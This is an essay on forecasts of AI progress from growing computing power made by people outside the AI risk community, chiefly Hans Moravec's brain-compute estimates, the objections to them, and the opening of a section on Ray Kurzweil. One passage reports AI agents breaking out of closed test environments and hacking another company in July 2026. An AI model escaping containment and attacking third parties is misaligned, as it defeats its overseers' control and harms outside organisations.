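# Forecasts of AI progress from growing computing power, made outside the AI risk community

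## The claim that AI risk thinkers alone saw it coming

Since at least the 1980s, researchers and inventors have published predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at intellectual work once computers become fast enough or cheap enough. The computing power that a given sum buys has grown by a large factor in every decade since, so anyone who believes that computing power sets the pace of AI can extend the trend to estimate the year when this will happen. Several people who have done this, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, did not regard AI as a likely catastrophe.

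People outside the AI risk community also saw it coming. AI risk thinkers here are people whose work at the time argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that its builders had to make it safe. Many come out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many work at small nonprofits. By November 2026 their alarm had grown sharply. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the worst fears of a machine takeover used to be about a date perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years, while many premises of the argument "remain hotly contested". Few readers can settle those premises themselves. It is easier to ask whether the people giving the warning have been right before, and several writers have said they have.

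### Who makes the claim

The Dutch historian Bregman makes the boldest version of this claim in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He asks readers to picture two groups of experts, one whose views sound reasonable but who have mispredicted AI for over a decade, and another whose views sound insane but who have predicted it well for just as long. Of the second group he writes, "For ten years, they've been proven right." He says they did it by looking at a graph of chips, algorithms and machine abilities and assuming that the line would keep rising exponentially.

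Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, makes a more careful case. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he attended an effective altruism conference and came away worried that talk of AI was distracting a useful movement from malaria nets. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. He writes that most computer scientists did not anticipate the success of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data), or at least not on the scale it reached, and so he trusts the people who predicted transformative AI and its dangers "much, much more". He discloses that he works for the grantmaker once called Open Philanthropy, long a major funder of AI safety work.

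A third statement comes from a long essay on the coming decade of AI that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his estimate that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" understood what was about to happen.

Most of these writers don't claim that AI risk thinkers alone saw it coming. Matthews writes of *most* computer scientists, which leaves room for exceptions. Aschenbrenner's few hundred are the people who understood the situation in 2024, whether or not they feared it. Bregman comes closest to the exclusive claim, because his two groups are people who think AI is a hoax and people who think catastrophe is near, which leaves out anyone who expected rapid progress but wasn't frightened by it.

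### Four things the claim can mean

"They saw it coming" is a loose phrase, and evidence that supports it in one sense can be worthless in another.

The claim can mean that AI risk thinkers forecast AI progress *better than mainstream experts* did. Showing this would require comparing both sides' predictions of the same events over the same years, but the available comparisons are looser. Bregman compares the group he considers prescient with Ed Zitron, a technology commentator. The engineer Dan Luu judged all but one of Zitron's 26 predictions wrong, but forecasting better than Zitron doesn't show that the group forecast better than computer scientists. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. He found it hard to conclude, on the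 broadest summary, anything but that they had got it "just right".

The successful forecasts that Bregman and Matthews cite are also fairly recent. Bregman's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who wrote in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly. Both came true. But Bregman's evidence for the essay's wider accuracy is a link to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, in which Kokotajlo assesses his own predictions. Matthews points to Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025, made at the end of 2024, were very accurate except that they put AI companies' revenue much too low. He also cites Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, against a likely $650–700 billion.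 These are good forecasts, but all were made after 2020, when large language models already existed and were known to improve with size, and some looked only a year or two ahead. Matthews makes a vaguer claim about the people he met in 2015, that they were open to the idea that AI might prove hugely important and improve quickly, and staked their careers on it. That was a good bet, but it didn't include a prediction of when this would happen.

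Bregman's newest evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He reports that the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also relies on a study released on 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models themselves. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones reported, and Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

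Critics reach the opposite verdict partly because they judge different predictions. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the essayist Casey Mock, who says the forecasts of the "doomer community" have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Much of Mock's complaint is about politics. He argues that people who treated governments as predictable players did not foresee what officials would do with a technology they had heard described as the hinge of history. A forecaster can be wrong about how defence secretaries will act and still be right about investment in data centres.

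The phrase can also mean that AI risk thinkers were *the only ones* who foresaw rapid progress. One sound counterexample would refute that, and Moravec and Kurzweil are candidates, since both published dates for human-level machines before 2000. Bregman's own explanation of the worried group's success also weakens the claim, because anybody can extend a rising line. But a great many people have made forecasts about AI over half a century, and readers remember the ones that came true and forget the rest, which is a selection effect. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a futurist circle best known in the 1990s, as a case in which speculation of this general kind went badly wrong. An outside forecaster who named the right decade is weak evidence against the claim unless the reasoning behind the date was also right.

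The claim can also mean that forecasting success makes the warnings about AI risk more credible, and this meaning gives the argument its force. This is a track-record argument. The reasoning is that people deserve trust on one question because they forecast another correctly. It has some merit. Many people dismissed the danger because they thought nobody would build such machines for a century, and each year of rapid progress weakens that objection. But extending a trend in chips and spending is a different skill from judging whether a machine more capable than its makers will do what they want, and there is no trend to extend for that second question.

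People who expect rapid AI progress also tend to fear its consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters who held both beliefs. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, above 10%. If such a group predicts progress accurately, its fears will seem better supported, whether or not the same reasoning produced both beliefs. Forecasters outside the AI risk community matter here because they expected rapid progress without sharing the fear.

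People within the community disagree about how far to trust its prominent forecasters. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, warned against relying too heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the early AI risk writers, and listed past technological forecasts of his that had gone wrong. Garfinkel himself called the examples "cherry-picked", so they don't measure Yudkowsky's overall record. He worried about newcomers deferring to famous figures, and added that nothing in his post implied that people should not be alarmed.

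Finally, the phrase can mean that AI risk thinkers *foresaw the danger itself*. That claim is about how machines behave, and one could establish it without reference to dates or computing power. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of closed test environments and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The incident prompted *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author had the AI model Claude assess several pre-2015 documents, and gave the same summary of the results for a Yudkowsky paper drafted in 2006 and for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: the shape of the problem mostly right, the shape of the technology mostly wrong. This is weak evidence, because he did not vet the assessments and Claude was judging intellectual forebears of the company that made it. The split verdict is still a useful hypothesis, because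 it implies that one can anticipate misbehaving machines while misjudging how people will build them. The catastrophe that these writers most feared has not happened, so nobody can yet judge that forecast.

One reader who replied to *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum had once found a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 "ludicrously optimistic". He now grants that the AI risk community was right about the trajectory, but calls its effect on the risk "a different debate".

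### Who counts as an outside forecaster

An outside forecaster is someone who forecast AI progress without believing at the time that catastrophe was likely. The term depends on a person's opinion about danger, not their employer or profession, so someone who mentioned risks in passing but expected things to go well is still outside.

The words "at that time" are there because people change sides. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was "not unreasonable". We can't use that statement to classify a forecast he made decades earlier. The same applies to people now famous for their work on safety. Amanda Askell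 and Buck Shlegeris, two of the people Matthews met in 2015, were not yet working on it full-time.

### Compute, and why more of it might make AI abler

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. It can be a rate, in operations per second, or a total, the number of operations a job takes. An operation is one elementary step, such as multiplying two numbers. Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 operations per second.

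Price-performance is how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys. Forecasters use it to turn an estimate of the computing power AI needs into a date. If price-performance doubles every *d* years, a machine *F* times as powerful as today's comes within the same budget after *d* × log₂*F* years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is 15 years if each takes 18 months and 20 years if each takes two. A tenfold error in the estimate of how much power AI needs shifts the date by a little over three doublings, or five years at the faster pace, so a forecast can be roughly right even if it relies on a crude guess about the brain. The date is just as sensitive to the size of the budget. A buyer with a thousand times the money reaches the same power ten doublings sooner, and "when a computer can do it" may refer to a government's supercomputer or a desktop machine.

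Training compute is the total calculation needed to train a model, and running compute is the rate of calculation needed to use it afterwards. Suppose a language model has a trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and needs two operations per parameter to produce each word. Writing 20 words a second takes 4 × 10^13 operations per second, which a machine that performs 10^14 can easily handle. If training the model took 10^25 operations, the same machine would need about 3,200 years to do it, and a hundred thousand such machines working together without any loss would need twelve days. Comparing a computer with a working brain gives an estimate only of running compute, so a forecaster who stops there leaves out most of the computing needed.

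There are several arguments that cheaper computing should lead to more capable AI. The oldest starts from the brain, which performs a finite amount of processing. A much slower machine probably cannot do everything a brain does, while a machine of equal speed might, so compute is a precondition. A stronger argument is that neural networks improve as they grow and as they train on more data. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are measured regularities by which a model's error falls predictably as data, model size or compute grows. On this view, more compute directly makes AI more capable. Cheaper computing also helps indirectly, because researchers can try more ideas and so find better methods sooner. Compute-centric forecasts, which date AI abilities mainly from how much computing power will be available or affordable, rest on some mixture of these arguments, and forecasters have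 seldom relied on all of them equally.

### A hardware date is not an AI date

A forecast that computers will reach a certain power by a certain year can draw on the industry's long and regular history. A forecast that they will then think like people also depends on whether the estimate of the required power is correct, whether somebody will know how to use that power, and whether the data and money for training will be available. In the example above, a machine fast enough to run the trillion-parameter model would still need a trained model to run.

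Yudkowsky argued this point against Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written partly as an imaginary dialogue between the two. In a note, he allows that Moravec "just about nailed" the hardware part. But he objects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, has many causes, so a correct guess about one of them is not enough to predict when it will arrive. He adds that AGI could still arrive in the year a flawed argument predicts.

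Five questions, put to every forecaster alike, keep these possibilities apart.

1. What date did the person give, and for what event? Human-level AI here means AI that can do what people can do across most intellectual tasks, but forecasters have used narrower and wider definitions, and some gave a range of years or a probability.
2. What quantity of compute did the person think necessary, was it for running or for training, and at what price?
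3. By what method did the person expect people to build AI: by writing out rules and knowledge, by copying the brain, or by letting a general system learn from data?
4. Which abilities did the person expect first? Someone who expected robots to master housework before any machine could write an essay had the wrong picture, even if the final date holds.
5. What did the person think of the danger when making the forecast? Someone who never raised the subject differs from someone who considered the danger and judged it small, and only the latter offers a rival judgement to set against the AI risk thinkers' own.

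## Hans Moravec: when computers would match the brain

Hans Moravec began forecasting human-level machines in the 1970s, as a doctoral student at Stanford University. He was trying to make a cart steer itself around obstacles using a television camera. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10 that carried out about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), took several minutes to process each picture. Moravec (1977) wrote in *Intelligent Machines* that he could often judge a change to his program only after it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours, and that many of the ideas he wanted to try would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower. He concluded that AI was far shorter of computing power than his colleagues liked to admit. He moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and kept revising his forecast for decades.

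### From a national project to a home computer

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimates had changed. The table combines that account with three of his earlier works: *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

| Year of forecast | Compute to match a brain (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
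|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked one-chip computers, for a few billion dollars | about 1984, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1976 | about 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | linked processors for $1 million | about 1986 |
| 1978 | about 10^12 | a $10 million general-purpose computer | by the 21st century |
| mid-1980s | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
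| 1998 | 10^14 | a $1,000 home computer | before 2030 |

In 1976 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by counting how often its neurons could switch. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to fire or not fire a thousand times a second, which makes 40 trillion binary changes a second. By a similar count, a PDP-10 managed at most ten million, so he put the brain at roughly a million times the power of a PDP-10. He thought a small computer that cost $1,000 was nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million of them would equal a brain and cost a billion dollars. Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. He expected the new market for microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall in price in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that, which would cut the cost of matching a brain to a million dollars within ten years.

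Slow hardware alone was enough to make that forecast wrong. Moravec later recorded that a typical workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and still delivered about 1 MIPS. A million dollars therefore bought about 100 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what he had projected. He also put the price of 1 MIPS in 1990 at $1,000, roughly what he had thought it cost in 1976. He must have overestimated the cheap machines of 1976, misjudged how fast they would improve, or both. In his 2004 review, he attributes the early misses to the lack of an Apollo-scale project and doesn't mention the million-dollar version of the forecast.

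In 1977 Moravec supposed that, if programs kept pace with hardware, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, and that fifteen years after that one would cost as much as a pocket calculator. A year later he was more cautious. He estimated that ten thousand of the largest scientific computers, running the right program, should match a person, but they would cost a hundred billion dollars, "an offer easily refused". He now expected truly smart machines in 2010, based on an analogy with evolution. Evolution had taken about 300 million years for each step from the first neuron to the worm, from the worm to simple vertebrates, and from those to people. Technology had taken about thirty years for each corresponding step, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so the next step was due in 2010. The analogy doesn't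 explain why the steps should keep taking thirty years.

By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected anyone to buy a supercomputer for AI, and he asked instead when computing power equal to the brain's would become cheap. He is now known mainly for his forecasts from then on. Between 1976 and 1998, the computing power he thought necessary rose a hundredfold and his expected date moved about forty years later. An assessment that cites the 1998 forecast as a success should also consider the earlier ones, since he reached them by much the same reasoning.

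### The retina calculation

The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In 1998 Moravec used it as an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing, because biologists understood its circuits well and engineers had written programs that do a similar job for robots. The retina reports to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre signals differences in light across one small patch of the image, or changes there over time, and so detects edges and movement. The whole retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection in comparable video. The arithmetic is short:

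- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times the retina's size = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, for the brain

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at 10^13 instructions per second. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold to 100 million MIPS. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina, and that a program can reproduce what the brain does without copying it cell by cell. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one a thousand instructions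 per second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, also used the figure of 100 million MIPS.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and took the close match as support for the estimate. But he had no independent reason to pick a thirtieth. A tenth or a thousandth would have seemed as plausible,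 so the match is weak evidence for the estimate.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. His target for matching the brain was a million times higher, which is twenty doublings. He had plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought since 1900, in a graph that the computer scientist Richard Sutton later reused. It showed computing power doubling every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 would end in 2017 at twelve months each, in 2027 at eighteen months and in 2037 at two years. His forecast of "before 2030" therefore allowed for progress to slow to the 1980s rate, but not to the post-war rate.

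### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Hardware as powerful as the brain matters only if AI improves as its hardware does. In 1998, many researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, because decades of work had produced so little. Moravec answered that the work had hardly begun. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computers researchers used for AI stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he estimated was barely enough to match an insect.

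Moravec blamed shrinking budgets for the lack of growth in AI programs' computing power before 1990. In the early days, defence money gave AI researchers access to the largest machines in existence, which cost about $10 million each. Funding fell after the Vietnam war, and researchers used million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Each generation provided the same power for less money, and the savings went into giving more people their own computer. In 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and prices had no need to fall further. The power available to a typical AI program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

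As evidence that computing power mattered, Moravec pointed to the progress that came as computers got faster. Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country a decade later. Programs that read print relied on hand-built detectors when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and began to learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. Computer chess also fits, because manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily while the rest of the field stalled. These examples are suggestive, but Moravec chose them himself, and they come mostly from vision, speech and games, where programs have to process a lot of raw data or search many possibilities. Hanson and others (1998) challenged this choice of fields, among other things, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange published in the same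 journal as the paper.

### What $1,000 bought in 2025

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, can perform about 56 trillion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second, or 5.6 × 10^13. This is a little over half of Moravec's target, about five years before his deadline. The RTX 5090, at $1,999, reaches about 105 trillion, slightly more than the target. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $1,999 is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. One more year of progress changes these figures by less than a factor of two, so the comparison also holds for 2026, and on this reading his forecast was nearly exact.

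But the units match only loosely. Moravec's MIPS came from standard tests of general-purpose processors, which carry out varied instructions in sequence. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it applies the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers at once. A desktop processor with sixteen cores, each running five billion cycles a second and completing three instructions per cycle, executes 240 billion instructions a second, or 240,000 MIPS. That is about 1/400 of Moravec's target. Starting from 100 MIPS in 1997, computing power doubled about nineteen times to reach the graphics card of 2025, or once every eighteen months, but only about eleven times to reach the desktop processor, or once every two and a half years. If general-purpose chips had been the only kind, his date would have slipped to the late 2040s.

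In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, objected that the paper assumed a general-purpose machine, and that specialised chips might match the brain sooner. Moravec agreed and mentioned the graphics hardware then appearing in computers, but thought that such an advantage "may be fleeting". The advantage has lasted. The graphics card is still the fairer comparison, because Moravec based his estimate on edge detection, which involves repetitive arithmetic that these cards do well.

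Moravec's memory forecast was clearly wrong. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which makes 10^14 bytes. He also argued that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second and would continue to, because customers find machines with any other ratio frustrating to use. The RTX 5080 has 16 billion bytes, less than 1/6,000 of his figure. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill more than sixty of these cards, so a $1,000 machine cannot hold one, even if it calculates fast enough.

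### The missing calculation, and two bets about money and method

Moravec's estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a program, not to train it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. At 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's $1,000 machine would take about 6,300 years to do that training. It might run a capable program, but it would be far too slow to train one.

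In 1998 Moravec pointed out that engineers can copy what one machine has learned into any number of others, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of anything that fits in a robot, to work through large training sets under human supervision. The manufacturer would then copy the results into many robots with modest processors. Companies now build AI in a similar way, with one expensive training run in a data centre and then a great many copies in use. But Moravec never estimated how much computation the training would take in total. A factory machine with 1,000 times the computing power he estimated for the brain would need more than six years to train GPT-4. Finishing in a hundred days would take about 23,000 times his brain estimate, even with no loss of efficiency.

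By Moravec's figures, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of a brain's computing power, and he expected those of a decade later to be more than sufficient. But he didn't think anyone would pay to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial person when millions of real ones were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he dated his forecast by the price of a home computer. David Villa, another commentator, thought the money worth spending simply to prove that it could be done. He added that a somewhat larger sum might take the machine beyond human level, after which the process could feed on itself and lead to very cheap and very powerful minds. Moravec replied that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions and that nobody with such money saw the need. He preferred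 to keep working patiently "towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash programme that might save a few years.

Villa was closer to what happened. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and much of what GPT-4 could do arrived before $1,000 bought 10^14 operations per second. A trained model is worth far more than one worker because its owner can run many copies at once and serve millions of people. Moravec had noticed that copies are nearly free, but he didn't apply this to the question of who would pay for the original. He was better at predicting where the money would come from. In the same exchange, he suggested that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers, and that commercial competition would come to matter more than academic AI.

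Moravec correctly expected learning to displace hand-written rules as computers grew more powerful, because a program that weighs its inputs against many hypotheses has more settings than any programmer can adjust by hand. But he did not expect the learning systems to be neural networks. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, listed neural nets with expert systems and fuzzy logic among the fads of the 1980s, which produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. In 1998 he told the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg that designs "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior for robots. He argued that the brain has to make do with masses of slow components, while fast serial processors do not. The systems that now write essays and computer programs are large neural networks running on masses of parallel circuits. His forecast of computing power did not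 depend on his view of neural networks, but his advice about what to build would have led researchers away from the method that worked.

### The great flood, and robots by 2040 or 2050

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water slowly flooding it. The lowlands are arithmetic and rote memory, the foothills are chess and theorem proving, and the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The peaks are high because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting sight and movement in our ancestors, while abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

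Computers did become good at chess and theorem proving before housework, as Moravec expected. But he placed social interaction among the hardest abilities for them to reach, and hundreds of millions of people now converse regularly with machines that cannot clear a table. The reason is that people have written down an enormous amount of conversation and reasoning for machines to learn from, and very little about how to move a hand. Moravec's picture does not obviously account for this difference.

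The plan he built on the flood went more badly wrong. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, described four generations of "universal robots", each with the computing power of a more advanced animal:

| Generation | Power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, perhaps by 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | lizard | almost any simple chore, from a fixed program |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | mouse | learning on the job from reward and punishment |
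| Third | 5 million MIPS | monkey | rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | human | abstract reasoning, joined to the simulation |

In 1991 he had placed the later stages in 2010–2020 for learning, 2020–2030 for simulation and 2030–2040 for reasoning. He expected only the machines of 2050 and after to be able to replace people in every essential task. In 1999 he predicted a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities for 2040. He therefore expected affordable hardware before 2030 and humanlike robots ten to twenty years later, but people who quote him often give only the earlier date.

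No robot on sale in 2010 could do nearly all simple chores. Moravec was right that home robots would start with small vacuum cleaners, and iRobot began selling its Roomba in 2002. But he expected sales of such machines to fund the development of more capable robots, with reasoning about the world coming last, in a machine that had already learned to see and handle things. The first programs that could reason in ordinary language about almost any subject had learned mainly from text and had no bodies. Machines still lack some of the abilities he listed, including the household skills he expected first.

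### Objections and replies

Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was the first to object that more speed would not produce intelligence. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas then current in AI would reach human level even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might still include Moravec's millionfold increase. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and lacked only the hardware, which McCarthy called "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one large picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. McCarthy argued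 that if speed were the only thing missing, Moravec could have shown a slow but complete solution to vision at once.

Moravec's complaint about his cart the following year is a fair answer to part of this. A researcher who waits hours for every result can run few experiments, so slow machines delay the discovery of methods as well as their use. But even on that account the methods had yet to be discovered, and McCarthy was right about that. His belief that a machine of 1 MIPS would be enough looks weaker, since nobody has come near human-level intelligence on such hardware.

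Hanson, an economist, asked what drives progress. If it is the computer on the typical researcher's desk, then a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers would then have 100 million MIPS each in year 20. If half were dismissed, the rest would reach that level in year 19, and if all but ten were dismissed, in year 14. But he thought ten people could not make enough attempts to find the right designs, since discovery depends partly on luck. Hanson replied that the model needed an estimate of how many attempts AI requires, and that without one it gives no reason to date AI by hardware alone.

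Many researchers had avoided vision and speech because those fields obviously needed fast machines. They worked instead on problems they believed were held back by a shortage of knowledge, meaning the great mass of facts that somebody would have to write into the program. His other question was why faster computers would help with those problems. Moravec agreed that intelligence needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed, and when Hanson pressed him he admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vast computing power. He still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress at the time. Later developments favour him, though for a reason he didn't describe. Engineers now train neural networks to extract knowledge from a large part of the world's digital text. This takes a great deal of compute, so the shortage of knowledge became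 in large part a shortage of computing power.

Sandberg questioned using the retina to estimate the brain's computing power, because the retina is flat and highly optimised, and the three-dimensional tissue of the cortex might compute more in the same volume. Counting neurons instead of volume makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, which would put Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too high (Sandberg wrote "too small", apparently by a slip). Sandberg's own estimate, however, was a hundred times higher than Moravec's. He counted about 100 trillion links between the small columns of cells that make up the cortex, each carrying about 100 signals a second, which gave 10^16 operations per second. Moravec defended scaling by volume. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, so tissue should be efficient per unit of volume rather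 than per cell. He admitted that his estimate could be wrong in either direction. At eighteen months per doubling, raising the estimate a hundredfold would delay the forecast by only about ten years, from "before 2030" to before 2040.

Włodzisław Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also promised great speed, in logical inferences per second, and had achieved little. Moravec replied that scale still mattered more than most of the field believed. He argued that a mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reason like a person, while the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak.

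Yudkowsky's December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, criticizes all estimates of this kind. Besides arguing that AGI has many causes, he compares the method to reasoning that, because a brain runs on 20 watts, AGI will come when computers consume 20 watts. He argues that matching the brain in some resource is almost no evidence of when somebody will work out how to use that resource. The watts comparison is weaker than it looks, because Moravec had shown programs in several fields improving as computers sped up, whereas nobody has found that machines become more capable merely by drawing more electricity. But Yudkowsky is still right that the date when hardware matches the brain is not the date when AI arrives. Moravec's early forecasts conflated the two dates by assuming that software would keep pace.

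Yudkowsky's essay also has an imaginary Moravec announce in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. One reader who checked the book in question, *Mind Children*, objected that Moravec made no such claim there. He expected a giant cluster of machines to match the brain by about 2010, but the heading of the relevant section puts human equivalence 40 years away, which points to 2028. The reader seems to be right about the book, but Moravec had published the 2010 date in his 1978 essay.

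Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing a more recent forecast. Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, which also starts from comparisons with biology, gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner. He once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He therefore objected to Moravec's reasoning far more than to his date.

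### Why he welcomed the robots

Moravec thought about the consequences from the start, and several of his expectations could appear in a warning about AI. In 1977 he predicted that intelligent machines would program and engineer their own software and hardware, making each generation cleverer and cheaper than the last. They would outclass people "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made". In 1978 he wrote that such machines threaten our existence because they compete for the same place in nature at lower cost. In 1991 he wrote that robots built as slaves would slowly develop purposes of their own.

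Moravec asked why any sane person would not try to delay all this, and gave two answers. A country that stopped alone would lose to its rivals, and the United States would lose either to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. If the whole species stopped, it would eventually be wiped out by a virus, an asteroid or something worse that only a large and capable civilisation could deal with. Neither answer rules out going more slowly. He also hoped that individuals might keep up by moving their minds into machines, and described a surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, one small piece at a time.

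These arguments rest on Moravec's view that robots are humanity's children, heirs to its culture though not its genes. He thought that because everyone dies and lives on only through children and culture, people should be glad to see that culture become as capable as possible. In 2000 he wrote that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, and that this alarmed him less than it alarmed many others. He thought people should give their successors every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

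Moravec is unusual among outside forecasters because he expected much of what AI risk thinkers fear, including the disappearance of humanity as they understand it, but did not call it a catastrophe. Someone who wants people to survive can accept his forecast about machines, reject his values, and become more worried about AI.

Moravec thought people could create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humans for a while, as some children look after elderly parents. He wrote in 2000 that such arrangements would need advance planning and diligent upkeep, and that it was "time to pay attention". But he believed that the future belonged to "wild" intelligences beyond human constraint, and that nobody had adequate tools for predicting what they would do.

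## Ray Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built a machine in the 1970s that read print aloud to blind people, and later sold speech-recognition software and music synthesisers. Kurzweil (2010) wrote in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that most inventions fail because their makers get the timing wrong. In about 1980 he therefore began collecting data on how quickly technologies improve, so that he could design products for the world as it would be when he finished them. He concluded that the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth exponential curves, and he used those curves to predict when a machine would think. He has given the same date, 2029, since 1999, unlike Moravec, who kept revising his.

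### The same date in three books

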